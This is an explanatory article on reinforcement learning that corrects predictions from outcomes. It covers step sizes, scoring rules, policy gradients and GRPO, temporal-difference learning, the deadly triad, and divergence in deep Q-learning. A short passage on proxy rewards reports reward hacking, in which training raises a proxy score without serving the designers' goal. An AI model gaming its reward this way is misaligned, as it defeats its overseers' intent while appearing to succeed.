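# Reinforcement learning that corrects predictions from outcomes, and when self-correcting agents are stable

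## What does it mean for an agent to correct its predictions from outcomes?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, improves by trial and error. The agent tries something, observes the result, gives it a numerical score, and changes itself so that later attempts score higher. In the early 1960s, for example, Donald Michie built a machine out of matchboxes that learned to play noughts and crosses. Each box stood for a position, and the coloured beads inside it stood for moves. After a game, Michie added or removed beads to make the moves just played more or less likely.

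Large language models now learn in much the same way. According to *Narrow Decision Models* (2026), a common way to adapt them to tasks with checkable answers is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a rule or test checks the model's answer. Other researchers have models forecast real events, then train them on the outcomes once the events happen. In all of these systems, the agent produces some of the data used to correct it, so it matters whether the process settles and what it settles on.

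### The loop

One turn of the loop has four steps, and then it starts again.

1. The agent makes a prediction or takes an action.
2. It observes the outcome: rain falls or stays away, a computer program passes its tests or fails them.
3. A formula turns the outcome into an error (the outcome minus the prediction) or a reward (a number that training tries to increase).
4. An update shifts the agent's adjustable numbers, its parameters, a little way in the direction that reduces the error or raises the reward.

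Two parts of an agent can change in step 4. The predictor estimates something not yet known, such as a probability or a future reward. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action or output; Michie's beads were a policy. A chess program may use one network to estimate the chance of winning and another to propose moves. In a language model, the predictor and policy tend to merge, because a stated probability is also output text. *Future-as-Label* (2026) uses this overlap by treating a forecast as a sampled decision and rewarding it only after the event has resolved. The model reasons about the event beforehand and ends with a forecast, and that whole attempt, from prompt to final answer, is one rollout.

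### A forecaster with one number

The smallest useful example has a single parameter. Suppose rain falls on 60% of days, independently from one day to the next, and the forecaster does not know this. Its entire predictor is a number V, the probability of rain it states each morning. In the evening it codes the outcome as 1 for rain or 0 for a dry day and applies

V ← V + α(outcome − V)

The bracket is the error, and α, the step size, is the fraction of the error that the update removes.

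If α = 0.1 and V = 0.5, rain raises V to 0.55 and a dry day lowers it to 0.45. Rain has probability 0.6, so V rises by 0.01 on average. At V = 0.6, rain raises V by 0.04 with probability 0.6, and a dry day lowers it by 0.06 with probability 0.4. These changes average to zero, and 0.6 is the only value of V where they do.

V still moves every single day, though. The new V is (1 − α) times the old one plus α times the outcome, and the outcome has variance 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. In the long run the variance of V must therefore satisfy

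Var(V) = (1 − α)² Var(V) + α² × 0.24

which gives Var(V) = α/(2 − α) × 0.24. With α = 0.1 that is about 0.0126, and its square root, the typical distance of V from 0.6, is about 0.11. Factory engineers rely on the same formula. The lecture notes *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts* derive it in order to decide when a drifting average of, say, piston-ring diameters signals a real fault and when it is only noise. A forecaster with α = 0.1 is as unsteady as someone who averages the last 19 days and forgets everything earlier, and a million more days of data would not steady it.

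A shrinking step size removes the wobble. If the forecaster uses α = 1/n on the nth day, V is the average of all outcomes so far. V's typical distance from 0.6 is then √(0.24/n), which is about 0.05 after 100 days and 0.005 after 10,000.

The general conditions go back to Robbins and Monro (1951), in *A Stochastic Approximation Method*, who wanted to find the level of some input, such as a dose, at which an experiment with noisy results gives a chosen average response. In their modern textbook form the conditions are

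Σ αₙ = ∞ and Σ αₙ² < ∞

The first condition makes the steps large enough in total to reach the answer from any starting point. The second makes them shrink fast enough for the noise to die out. Steps of size 1/n meet both conditions. Robbins and Monro, who wrote the first condition in a different but equivalent form, proved that the mean squared distance from the answer goes to zero.

Steps can also shrink too fast. If the forecaster starts at V = 0 and α is 1/4, then 1/8, then 1/16, and so on, the steps have a finite sum, and V could not pass 0.43 even if it rained every day. On average, V settles at about 0.25, well below the true chance of rain.

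Practitioners seldom use step sizes that meet the Robbins-Monro conditions, because the world changes. Suppose that after 1,000 days the frequency of rain drops from 0.6 to 0.3. The forecaster with α = 0.1 closes half the gap in about a week, while the one with α = 1/n needs another 1,000 days. The drawback of a constant step is the permanent spread in V. The long-run average of V is exactly right in the rain example, but *Computing the Bias of Constant-step Stochastic Approximation with Markovian Noise* (2024) reviews results showing that in more complicated systems a constant step can also leave the average off target, by an amount roughly proportional to α.

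### Scoring the forecasts

A spread of 0.11 makes the rain forecaster's predictions worse by a fairly small amount. Forecast accuracy is usually measured by the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome coded 0 or 1, so lower is better. For the rain forecaster, the expected score is 0.24 + (V − 0.6)². A forecaster that always states 0.6 averages 0.24, and one that always states 1.0 averages 0.40. The fluctuation in V adds its variance, 0.0126, to the 0.24, for a total of about 0.253.

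The score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to misstate their beliefs. Scores with this property are now called proper scoring rules. His original version adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and is double today's figure. He illustrated it with ten real forecasts, and it rained after three of them. On today's scale the forecasts scored 0.095, while repeating the best constant forecast, 0.3, would have scored 0.21.

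Calibration is a different property, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* gives the example of a forecaster who is well calibrated if events he assigns a probability of 30% happen 30% of the time in the long run. As Brier had already pointed out, a calibrated forecast can still be uninformative. Suppose half of all days start cloudy, and rain follows on 90% of the cloudy days and 30% of the clear ones. A forecaster who says 0.6 every morning and one who looks at the sky and says 0.9 or 0.3 are both perfectly calibrated, but the first has an average squared error of 0.24 and the second 0.15.

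Neither property can be judged from a single outcome. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, points out that a forecast of 0.7 is calibrated only in aggregate, since about 30% of such events should not happen. This is a problem for training, which often has only one outcome per question. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) gives the example of rolling a six with a fair die, where the right forecast is 1/6. If the six comes up, that forecast has a Brier score of 0.69 while a forecast of 1.0 has a perfect 0, so the update favours the 1.0 forecast. Over many rolls, the 1/6 forecast does much better, averaging 0.14 against 0.83. The correction is right on average but can be badly wrong on any given update, which is why small updates and large numbers of questions are so important.

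### Seeing only the consequence of the chosen action

The rain forecaster sees whether it rained no matter what it forecast, so, unlike many agents, it can work out how every possible forecast would have scored. Supervised learning corrects predictions in the same way, since the data contain the right answer and the update moves the output towards it.

Reinforcement learning also works when the outcome doesn't show which choice would have been right. *Narrow Decision Models* gives the example of a system that routes messages to different units of an organisation. After sending a message, the system learns only whether it chose the right unit, not which unit would have been right. It therefore has to try different units and make the successful choices more likely.

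The policy-gradient rule does this in one line:

θ ← θ + η × advantage × ∇θ log πθ(y | x)

Here x is the input or prompt, y is the output the agent sampled, πθ is the policy with parameters θ, and η is the step size. The last factor is the direction of change in the parameters that most increases the log-probability of y. The advantage is the reward minus a baseline, so the update makes y more likely if the reward was above the baseline and less likely if it was below.

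Suppose the router picks unit 1 with probability 0.7 and unit 2 otherwise, and its only parameter is the log-odds of picking unit 1. Messages have been reaching the right unit 60% of the time, so the baseline is 0.6. If the router picks unit 1 and is wrong, the reward is 0, the advantage is −0.6, and the derivative of the log-probability is 0.3. With η = 1, the log-odds fall by 0.18, and the probability of picking unit 1 drops from 0.70 to about 0.66. The probability of picking unit 2 rises only because the two probabilities have to sum to one.

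With language models, the baseline often comes from a group of rollouts on the same prompt. *F-GRPO* (2026) describes a set-up in which the policy generates several independent rollouts, and each typically receives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) then compares each rollout's reward with the group's average. If one of four rollouts is correct, the average is 0.25, so before any rescaling the correct rollout has an advantage of +0.75 and the other three have −0.25 each. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

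What an agent learns also depends on whose decisions it learns from. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes on-policy methods as improving the same policy that generates the data, and off-policy methods as learning about one policy from data that another produced. A router that learns from its own decisions today is on-policy, while one that learns from last year's log of human dispatchers' decisions is off-policy. That log may contain little information about choices the dispatchers rarely made.

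In forecasting, the outcome is visible whatever the forecast was, but reinforcement learning is still useful for training the reasoning text that comes before the forecast. Nobody has a correct version of that text to copy, so supervised learning has no target to fit. *Future-as-Label* samples whole chains of reasoning and rewards them by how the final forecast turned out. A single reward has to cover hundreds of intermediate steps, and *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* describes such outcome-only rewards as sparse, highly variable and weak at assigning credit to particular steps.

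### Three meanings of "converges"

People who say that a learning process has converged may mean that the parameters have stopped moving, that the behaviour has stopped changing, or that accuracy has reached the best attainable level.

An agent's behaviour can converge even when its parameters do not. If a forecaster uses a constant α of 0.1, its parameters never stop changing. But if it advises taking an umbrella whenever V is above 0.2, its advice almost never changes, because it would take about eleven dry days in a row for V to fall from 0.6 to below 0.2.

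The more worrying case is an agent whose parameters and behaviour have both settled in the wrong place. In the router example, suppose that unit 1 is right for 60% of messages and unit 2 for 80%, and that the router can't tell the messages apart. It keeps an average success rate for each unit, starting both at zero, and always picks the unit with the higher average, breaking ties in favour of unit 1. The first message goes to unit 1, and so does every later one, because unit 1's average can't fall below zero and unit 2, which is never tried, keeps its starting average of zero. The router's estimate for unit 1 converges to the correct value, 0.6, but the router stays at 60% success when it could reach 80% by always picking unit 2.

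The router failed because it never explored, so it never collected the data that would have exposed its mistake. Every reward was accurate, and the step sizes met the Robbins-Monro conditions. The run looks successful because the prediction errors average out to zero and the curves are flat. Rawat warns that in full-sized systems, too, reinforcement learning algorithms can converge to suboptimal policies without any diagnostic sign.

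What counts as "best attainable" also depends on what the agent can represent. The forecaster that says 0.6 every morning has converged in all three senses if it can represent only a single fixed forecast. If it can also see the clouds but still says 0.6 every morning, it has not converged in the third sense.

### Where the correction comes from

So far, every correction has come from a real outcome. Often no outcome is available, or it arrives too late, so designers use another source of correction. There are four possible sources, and they fail in different ways.

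A real outcome is an event that occurs or a check that passes. The checks that *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) lists for mathematics and code are exact comparison with a reference answer, symbolic verifiers and unit tests. It describes rewards from such checks as reliable and hard for the policy to manipulate directly. The main difficulties with real outcomes are noise and delay, as with the die.

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what the designers want. It can be a second model trained to predict human ratings, a language model acting as judge, or a scoring rubric. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) argues that these evaluators introduce their own biases and prevent the policy from becoming more competent than the evaluator. Training can also raise the proxy score in ways that do not serve the designers' goal, which is known as reward hacking.

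The third source is another prediction. A chess program that rates its position at 0.5, makes a move and then rates the new position at 0.7 can raise the first estimate towards the second without waiting for the game to end. This method, called bootstrapping, is fast, but any error in the later estimate passes into the earlier one.

Finally, the reward can come from the model's own judgement, for instance when training rewards the answer that most of its rollouts reach, or answers the model is confident in. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) sorts methods that don't use human-provided labels by where the reward comes from, into intrinsic and external rewards.

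*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) provides direct evidence that the source of the reward matters. It compared noisy but verified rewards with rewards that the model generated itself. Some models, on some subjects, tolerated a moderate share of wrong labels, but replacing the labels altogether was much worse under prolonged training. Rewarding the model's own certainty led to collapse in every setting, and rewarding the majority answer helped only models already specialised in mathematics. That exception is hard to explain if self-generated rewards are just noisier versions of real ones. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) still describes when label-free training works as unsettled.

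## What happens when a prediction is corrected using another prediction?

Suppose that each day a forecaster estimates the chance of rain on the coming Saturday. She says 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday. She could wait until Saturday to correct all her forecasts towards the actual weather. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, analysed a quicker method, in which she uses Tuesday's forecast to raise her forecast for days like Monday towards 75%. Tuesday's forecast uses an extra day of evidence, so it is usually better, and it is available four days before the outcome.

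Sutton called these temporal-difference (TD) methods because the error is the difference between predictions made at successive times. They are the standard form of bootstrapping. Arthur Samuel's 1959 draughts program had already used this idea, adjusting its evaluation of each position towards its evaluation of the next.

When an agent corrects one prediction using another, the update can also change the prediction used as the target. Whether the errors then shrink or compound depends on how the agent stores its predictions and which situations it trains on.

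### The temporal-difference error

In most applications rewards can arrive at any step, and the agent has to predict the total still to come. Later rewards usually count for less. A reward k steps away counts γᵏ times its face value, where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. The value of a state is the expected discounted total from that state onwards, and V is the agent's estimate of it. After one step the agent knows the reward r and the state it has reached, so it can compute an error and correct the earlier estimate:

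δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

V(now) ← V(now) + αδ

This is the rain forecaster's rule from the previous section with r + γV(next), the target, in place of the outcome.

Suppose an agent always passes through three states, A, B and C, and receives a reward of 1 on leaving C, which ends the episode. With γ = 0.9, the true values are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. All estimates start at zero, and α = 0.5. On the first pass, the steps out of A and B have an error of 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, so V(A) and V(B) stay at zero. The step out of C has an error of 1, which raises V(C) to 0.5. On the second pass, B has a target of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so V(B) rises to 0.225. V(A) first rises on the third pass.

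| | V(A) | V(B) | V(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pass 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After pass 2 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| After pass 3 | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| True value | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

Learning from the final outcome would have been faster here, since it would have moved V(A) to 0.405 on the first pass. TD learning does better when outcomes are noisy. Suppose that on Wednesday the forecaster sees a cloud pattern she has never seen before. On Thursday it turns into a familiar one that precedes a wet Saturday nine times out of ten, but this Saturday is dry. Learning from the outcome would push her estimate for the new pattern towards 0, whereas TD learning would push it towards 0.9, which draws on many earlier weeks. Sutton argued that most real prediction problems have this step-by-step structure, and that TD methods learn faster and predict better on them. The two approaches are the same when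 the full answer arrives at once.

He also showed how closely the two approaches are related. If the forecasts are 0.5, 0.75 and 0.6 and it then rains, which counts as 1, the changes are +0.25, −0.15 and +0.4. They add up to 0.5, the outcome minus the first forecast. A TD method can therefore produce the same weight changes as ordinary supervised learning for a linear predictor while spreading the computation over the sequence. If sequences have up to M steps, it often needs only 1/M of the memory and computing speed. A parameter λ between 0 and 1 sets where a method falls between the two approaches. Each error also adjusts the prediction made k steps earlier, with its weight multiplied by λᵏ. The method matches supervised learning when λ = 1 and corrects only the latest prediction when λ = 0.

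The first famous success was TD-Gammon, which Gerald Tesauro built at IBM in the early 1990s. A neural network estimated the chance of winning from each backgammon position and learned by playing against itself, correcting each estimate towards the estimate for the next position. It played nearly as well as the best human players. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, counts it among the advances that came from experiment and engineering, and many theoretical questions about such systems are still open.

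### When the values settle

The simplest agents keep a separate value for every state in a table. For them, TD learning converges to the true values as long as the agent keeps visiting every state and its step sizes meet the Robbins-Monro conditions. It converges because the discount factor γ shrinks the errors in the targets. If the worst entry in the table is off by 10 and γ = 0.99, then on average no target is off by more than 9.9, because the reward in each target is real and only the discounted part is a guess. Every update therefore pulls towards a table with a smaller worst error. An operation that shrinks the worst error in this way is called a contraction. The argument holds however often the agent visits one state compared with another, so off-policy data don't prevent convergence.

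*Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (Chen and Maguluri, 2026) surveys how fast such methods converge. As with the rain forecast, a constant step size leaves a lasting error. If the step size at update k is proportional to 1/k, with a large enough constant, the paper's bound on the mean squared error also falls in proportion to 1/k.

A table of values for every state is impractical for backgammon, let alone for camera images. The usual alternative, function approximation, is to describe each state with a few numbers, called features, and compute its value from them. In the linear version, the value is a weighted sum of the features, and learning adjusts the weights. There are usually far fewer weights than states, so correcting one state's value changes the values of others.

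Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that linear TD learning still converges with probability 1 if the agent trains on states as they come up while it follows the policy it is evaluating. The features must not duplicate one another, and the step sizes must meet the usual conditions. The limit is generally not the best approximation that the features allow, but there is a bound on how much worse it can be. Their conference paper, *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, gives it as

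error of the TD limit ≤ (1 − λγ)/(1 − γ) × error of the best fit

Both errors are root-mean-square errors that weight each state by how often the policy visits it. With λ = 1 the factor is 1, so the limit is the best fit. With λ = 0 and γ = 0.99, it is 100, which would make the guarantee almost useless.

A footnote in the 1997 paper credits V. Papavassiliou with a tighter bound. The proof for λ = 0 is short. Let e be the error of the TD limit and b the error of the best fit to the true values. The TD limit is itself the best fit to the TD targets, and those targets are at most γe from the true values, so the two fits are at most γe apart. The difference between them is at right angles to the best fit's error, so by Pythagoras e² ≤ b² + γ²e², and e is at most b/√(1 − γ²). With γ = 0.99 that is about 7b. This is still a large error, but it is only the worst case, and Tsitsiklis and Van Roy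 cite experiments in which values of λ below 1 often made learning much faster.

The theorem covers only prediction for a fixed policy, whereas most applications need an agent that keeps changing its policy to follow its latest estimates.

### Two states and one weight

The requirement to train on the states that the policy visits matters a great deal. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) explains why with an example from Tsitsiklis and Van Roy. Two states share a single weight w. The first state's estimated value is w and the second's is 2w. All rewards are zero, so the true values are zero and w = 0 is correct.

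Suppose the agent trains only on the step from the first state to the second. The error is γ × 2w − w, and the update is

w ← w + α(2γw − w) = w × (1 + α(2γ − 1))

With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, every update multiplies w by 1.098. If w starts at 1, it reaches about 107 after 50 updates and keeps growing. Each update moves the first state's value towards a target of 1.98w, but this also moves the target further away. The same happens for any γ above 0.5 and any positive step size, so a smaller step size only slows the growth.

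The missing data would have stopped the growth. Suppose that the second state usually leads back to itself, and that the process stays there for 20 steps on average before it ends. A typical episode then contains one update from the first state and 20 from the second:

- The step from the first state to the second multiplies w by 1.098.
- Each of the 19 steps from the second state back to itself has a target of 1.98w and a current value of 2w. The error is −0.02w, and since the second state's value changes by 2 for every unit of w, the update multiplies w by 0.996.
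- The last step ends the process, so its target is 0 and its error −2w. It multiplies w by 0.6.

Altogether, the episode multiplies w by about 0.61. Updates to the second state correct the inflated value used in the first state's update, but w shrinks only if the second state is updated often enough. If the agent trains equally often on the two states, each pair of updates multiplies w by about 1.07 on average, and w still diverges.

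Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's general proof follows the same logic. One round of TD learning replaces the values with their targets, then fits the features to those targets. If the measure of error weights states by how often the policy visits them, the first step shrinks differences to at most γ times their size, and the second cannot enlarge them. With any other weights, the fitting can stretch errors by more than the discount shrinks them. They also proved that for any sampling frequencies fixed without regard to the process, TD learning diverges for some process and some set of features.

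Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's paper contains another counterexample, with three states, zero rewards and a single parameter that moves the three values along an outward spiral. The data are on-policy, and the targets are always closer to zero than the current values. But the point on the spiral nearest to the target is further out than the current one, so the parameter grows without limit. Unlike the two-state example, this one doesn't need off-policy data, but it does need a nonlinear function. They called the spiral somewhat contrived and left open whether an ordinary neural network could diverge in this way.

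### Baird's counterexample and the deadly triad

Leemon Baird published the best-known counterexample in 1995. The version that is now standard has seven states, all rewards are zero, and the policy being evaluated always moves to state 7. The values are estimated using eight weights. States 1 to 6 each have the estimated value 2wᵢ + w₈, where wᵢ is the state's own weight, and state 7 has the estimated value w₇ + 2w₈. Setting every weight to zero gives the correct values, so the problem is not that the features are too crude.

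Suppose w₇ starts at 10, the other weights start at 1, and the agent updates all seven states equally often. States 1 to 6 have a value of 3 and state 7 has a value of 12, so every state's target is 0.99 × 12 = 11.88. The updates in states 1 to 6 raise the shared weight w₈ strongly, and the update in state 7 lowers it very slightly. After one sweep through the states with α = 0.01, the six values have risen to about 3.89. But because w₈ counts double in state 7, that state's value has risen to 13.06, so the gap between the six values and their target has grown from 8.88 to 9.04. Further sweeps drive the weights towards infinity. The updates involve no randomness, so noise does not cause this divergence. An agent following the policy would spend nearly all its time in state 7, where the updates lower the value.

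Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, in their textbook on reinforcement learning, named the combination behind these failures the deadly triad:

- Function approximation, so that an update to one state changes the values of others.
- Bootstrapping, so that the target contains the agent's own estimates.
- Off-policy data, so that the agent may rarely correct the estimates it relies on.

Dropping any one of them removes this kind of failure. A table stores each state's value separately, so updating one value doesn't change the others. Using full outcomes as targets makes learning an ordinary least-squares problem, which has a stable solution no matter how often each state is sampled. With on-policy data, the linear theorem applies.

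Designers are still reluctant to give up approximation, bootstrapping or off-policy learning. Approximation is unavoidable in large problems, bootstrapping saves time and reduces noise, and off-policy learning lets an agent reuse old experience. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, points out that on-policy learning improves the values and the policy together, so they become consistent with each other, whereas off-policy data may never match the values the agent is trying to learn. Off-policy data also cause errors in language-model training, even without bootstrapping.

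### How often deep Q-learning really diverges

The deep Q-network (DQN), which DeepMind introduced in 2013, learned to play Atari video games from the images on the screen. It was one of the most successful algorithms of the 2010s, even though by this reasoning it should not have worked, because it has all three parts of the triad. It uses Q-learning, which estimates a value q(state, action) for each action and takes as its target the reward plus γ times the highest value available in the next state. A neural network estimates these values, and it is trained on data from a replay buffer, a store of past steps that earlier versions of the policy produced.

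Q-learning also tends to overestimate values because its target uses the highest estimate among the available actions. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The higher of the two estimates averages 0.5, so the target is too high even though neither estimate is biased. According to *Double Q-learning for Value-based* (2025), this overestimation can persist throughout training when agents bootstrap from imperfect estimates. Double Q-learning reduces it by choosing the best action with one set of estimates and taking that action's value from another.

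Van Hasselt and colleagues measured how much all this matters in practice. They trained 336 variants of DQN on 57 Atari games, three times each, which makes more than 57,000 runs of about 20 million frames. The variants differed in four respects:

- They used one of four targets: plain Q-learning, Q-learning with a separate target network (a copy of the network that changes only now and then), double Q-learning, and an "inverse" version that reduces overestimation but takes its values from the network being trained.
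- They counted 1, 3 or 10 steps of real rewards before adding an estimate.
- Their networks came in four sizes.
- They replayed steps with large errors more often to varying degrees, which makes the data more off-policy.

The experimenters limited rewards to between −1 and 1 and set γ to 0.99, so no true value could exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. They called any estimate beyond that limit soft divergence.

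No run diverged to numbers too large for the computer to represent, but soft divergence was common. It occurred in 61% of runs with plain Q-learning and 33% with the inverse version. The most stable methods were double Q-learning, at about 10%, and ordinary Q-learning with a target network.

Most of the changes had the effect the theory predicts. Plain Q-learning with one-step targets soft-diverged in 94% of runs, and ten-step targets, which rely less on the agent's own estimates, cut this to 21%. Heavier replay of large errors raised the rate from 52% to 77% for plain Q-learning and from 2% to 23% for double Q-learning. Larger networks played better, but with plain Q-learning they soft-diverged in 67% of runs, compared with 53% for small networks. The experimenters had expected larger networks to soft-diverge less often because they would behave more like tables.

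Many of the runs recovered, with estimates often rising above a million and then falling back below 100. Something similar happens on a small scale in the two-state example when a second adjustable parameter u is added, so that the values become w(1 + u) and w(2 + u). The estimates first seem to diverge and then return to zero. Extra parameters let the network separate states that it at first treated alike, which may be why real networks fare better than the textbook examples.

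Runs with unrealistic values tended to play badly, but some runs of plain Q-learning had values around 1,000 and still played reasonably well, presumably because choosing an action needs only the right ranking. The best single setting used plain Q-learning, with ten-step targets, a large network and uniform replay. The runs were short and covered one family of games with limited rewards, so the percentages will not carry over to other problems. They do show that the absence of infinite values is a weak standard, since an agent can meet it and still have values that are wrong by a factor of 10,000 for part of its training.

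### Remedies and their costs

The TD update treats its target as fixed, so it changes V(now) without accounting for the effect on V(next). Baird's own remedy, residual gradients, accounts for both effects when lowering the squared error δ². In the two-state example, δ = 0.98w, so lowering δ² moves w toward zero. With α = 0.1, each update multiplies w by about 0.90.

Minimizing the squared difference between a prediction and its target can bias the learned values when the next state is random. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) explains that a single sampled target is right on average, but its square is not, because squaring adds the variance of the target. Suppose a start state leads with equal probability to state L, which always ends with a reward of 0, or to state R, which always ends with a reward of 1, and γ = 1. The true values of the three states are 0.5, 0 and 1,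 and a table can store them. But the average squared error is lowest when L has the value 0.25 and R has the value 0.75, because moving these values closer together reduces the change in value after the start state. To remove this bias, the agent needs two independent samples of what follows the same state, which a simulator can provide but the real world seldom does.

Gradient TD methods get round this by learning a second set of weights. The best known is TD with gradient correction, or TDC. With a single feature, whose value is φ now and φ′ in the next state, it makes two updates at each step:

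h ← h + β(δ − hφ)φ

w ← w + α(δφ − γφ′hφ)

The extra weight h learns to predict the error δ from the feature, averaging over many visits, so it replaces the second sample. The last term in the second line corrects for the update's effect on the target. In the two-state example, φ = 1 and φ′ = 2, so h settles at 0.98w. The change in w is then α(0.98w − 1.98 × 0.98w), or about −0.96αw, and the weight shrinks to zero.

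TDC needs a second step size, and the proofs require h to learn much faster than w, so the value estimates may improve slowly. When van Hasselt and colleagues reviewed such methods in 2018, few had been extended to nonlinear functions and practitioners had not widely adopted them.

Practitioners mostly turned to target networks instead. DQN computes its targets with an older copy of the network, which was replaced every 10,000 frames in van Hasselt and colleagues' experiments. The target stays fixed between replacements while the network learns to match it. This helped a lot on Atari, but it does not remove the cause of divergence. If the two-state agent copies its weight every 50 updates, w gets very close to its frozen target of 1.98 times the old weight before each copy raises the target again. The weight roughly doubles every 50 updates, whereas without the target network it would grow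 a hundredfold. The growth is slower but still has no limit, and the agent always learns from out-of-date estimates.

Target networks may also be unnecessary if the updates are more stable. Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, approximated how one update changes all the network's values and asked when the update is a contraction, as it is when values are stored in a table. They used this analysis to build an algorithm for simulated robot control that was stable without target networks or multiple value estimates and performed near or above the best methods of the time.

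*Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (2024) reaches a similar result using two standard tools: layer normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals to a common size, and ℓ2 regularisation, which penalises large weights. The two-state example gives a rough idea of why rescaling helps. The weight w grows because the second state's feature is twice as large as the first's. If the agent rescales both features to 1, each update multiplies w by 1 + 0.1 × (0.99 − 1) = 0.999, so w stops growing. Rescaling a single feature makes the two states indistinguishable, but a network has many features and can still distinguish states by the pattern across them.

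The resulting algorithm, PQN, has no target network and no large replay buffer. On Atari it saved 26 gigabytes of memory and ran 50 times faster than the traditional DQN set-up. Much of the speedup comes from running many games at once on a graphics chip, whereas the DQN set-up runs one game on an ordinary processor. PQN is therefore best suited to problems with a fast simulator. Another drawback is that the penalty on large weights pulls estimates towards smaller values, whether or not these are more accurate.

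### Recent theorems and what they leave open

Mahadevan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first proof that linear TDC with eligibility traces, the running record that implements λ, converges with probability 1 on off-policy data. The hard part was showing that the weights stay bounded. Earlier proofs assumed this, or forced it by pulling the weights back when they strayed too far, or treated successive data points as independent, even though each state depends on the one before. Mahadevan and colleagues showed that the fast weights can never grow much beyond the largest value the slow weights have reached so far, and then that the slow weights stay bounded too.

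In 2024 Sean Meyn proved that the weights in Q-learning with linear features, long suspected of diverging, stay bounded under a suitable exploration rule. *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L2* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2025) then established how quickly the weights approach a bounded region. In these results the agent collects its own data, mixing random actions with actions that its current estimates favour. Baird's counterexample still stands, because its data come from a fixed source that doesn't depend on the estimates. Even when the weights stay bounded, they may never converge, and the values they produce aren't guaranteed to be accurate.

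No comparable theorem covers deep networks as people use them. Rawat lists the lack of global convergence guarantees outside the tabular case among the main weaknesses of reinforcement learning. The analysis behind PQN explains why normalisation and regularisation make TD learning more stable, but a stable network can still settle on poor values. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy left open in 1997 whether an ordinary neural network can diverge as their spiral does, and the answers so far have been mainly experimental.

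Engineers can watch for impossible values. If no reward exceeds 1 and γ = 0.99, an estimate of 1,000 must be wrong. An estimate of 40 for a state whose true value is 5 passes this check, and the TD error may not reveal the mistake either, because the next state's estimate can be too high by a similar amount. To find such a mistake, the agent has to play on from that state and compare the estimate with the rewards it receives.

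## How is a real outcome turned into a change in the model?

Suppose a language model forecasts whether a central bank will cut interest rates next month. The bank's announcement provides a yes or no answer, which training has to convert into small changes to billions of parameters. This requires a scoring formula and an update rule. A poor choice of either can leave the model with the wrong probabilities, even if every outcome it learned from was accurate.

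### From a forecast to a gradient

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, trained a language model on about 1,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. All the events took place after the model's release, so it could not have memorised the results. A single forecast goes through these steps:

1. The model receives a question, the rules for settling it and a date to treat as today. It can search for news articles published up to that date, read them and run short calculations.
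2. It reasons in text between searches and ends with a probability for each possible answer. Because the model picks its words partly at random, 16 rollouts on the same question produce 16 different chains of reasoning and a range of forecasts.
3. The training program compares each forecast with the outcome, which the model never sees. The reward is minus the Brier score, with a penalty for badly formatted output. If the bank cuts rates, a forecast of 0.6 earns −0.16 and a forecast of 0.8 earns −0.04. (Ye and colleagues add up the squared errors over all the answers, which doubles these figures for a yes/no question.)
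4. The program subtracts the group's average from each reward to get the advantages, then applies the policy-gradient rule to all the text the model wrote.

The stated probability is ordinary text, so the update makes the text "0.8" and the reasoning before it more likely, and the text "0.6" and the reasoning before it less likely. The rain forecaster's rule would instead move the number 0.6 towards 1.

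### Why the Brier and log scores reward honesty

Let q be the true probability of an event and p the forecast. The expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on the forecast, and (p − q)² is zero only when p = q. The expected score is therefore lowest when the forecaster reports the true probability, which makes the Brier score proper. If q = 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 averages 0.21, a forecast of 0.9 averages 0.25 and a forecast of 1 averages 0.30.

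The main alternative is the log score, which is log p if the event happens and log(1 − p) if it doesn't, so higher is better. Its expected value changes with p at the rate

q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p) = (q − p)/(p(1 − p))

This is positive when p is below q and negative when p is above it, so the log score is proper too.

The two scores penalize surprises very differently. If an event happens after a forecast of 0.01, the Brier score is 0.98, close to its maximum of 1. The log score is −4.6, and it falls without limit as the forecast approaches 0. This difference affects training because the policy-gradient rule multiplies the whole update by the advantage. Suppose two rollouts forecast 0.6 and 0.7 and the event happens. Their advantages are ±0.035 under the Brier score and ±0.077 under the log score. If the forecasts were 0.01 and 0.05 instead, the Brier advantages would be about the same, ±0.039,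 but the log advantages would be about ten times larger, ±0.80. Under the log score, a few unlikely events can therefore dominate a batch of training data, which makes the gradients noisier.

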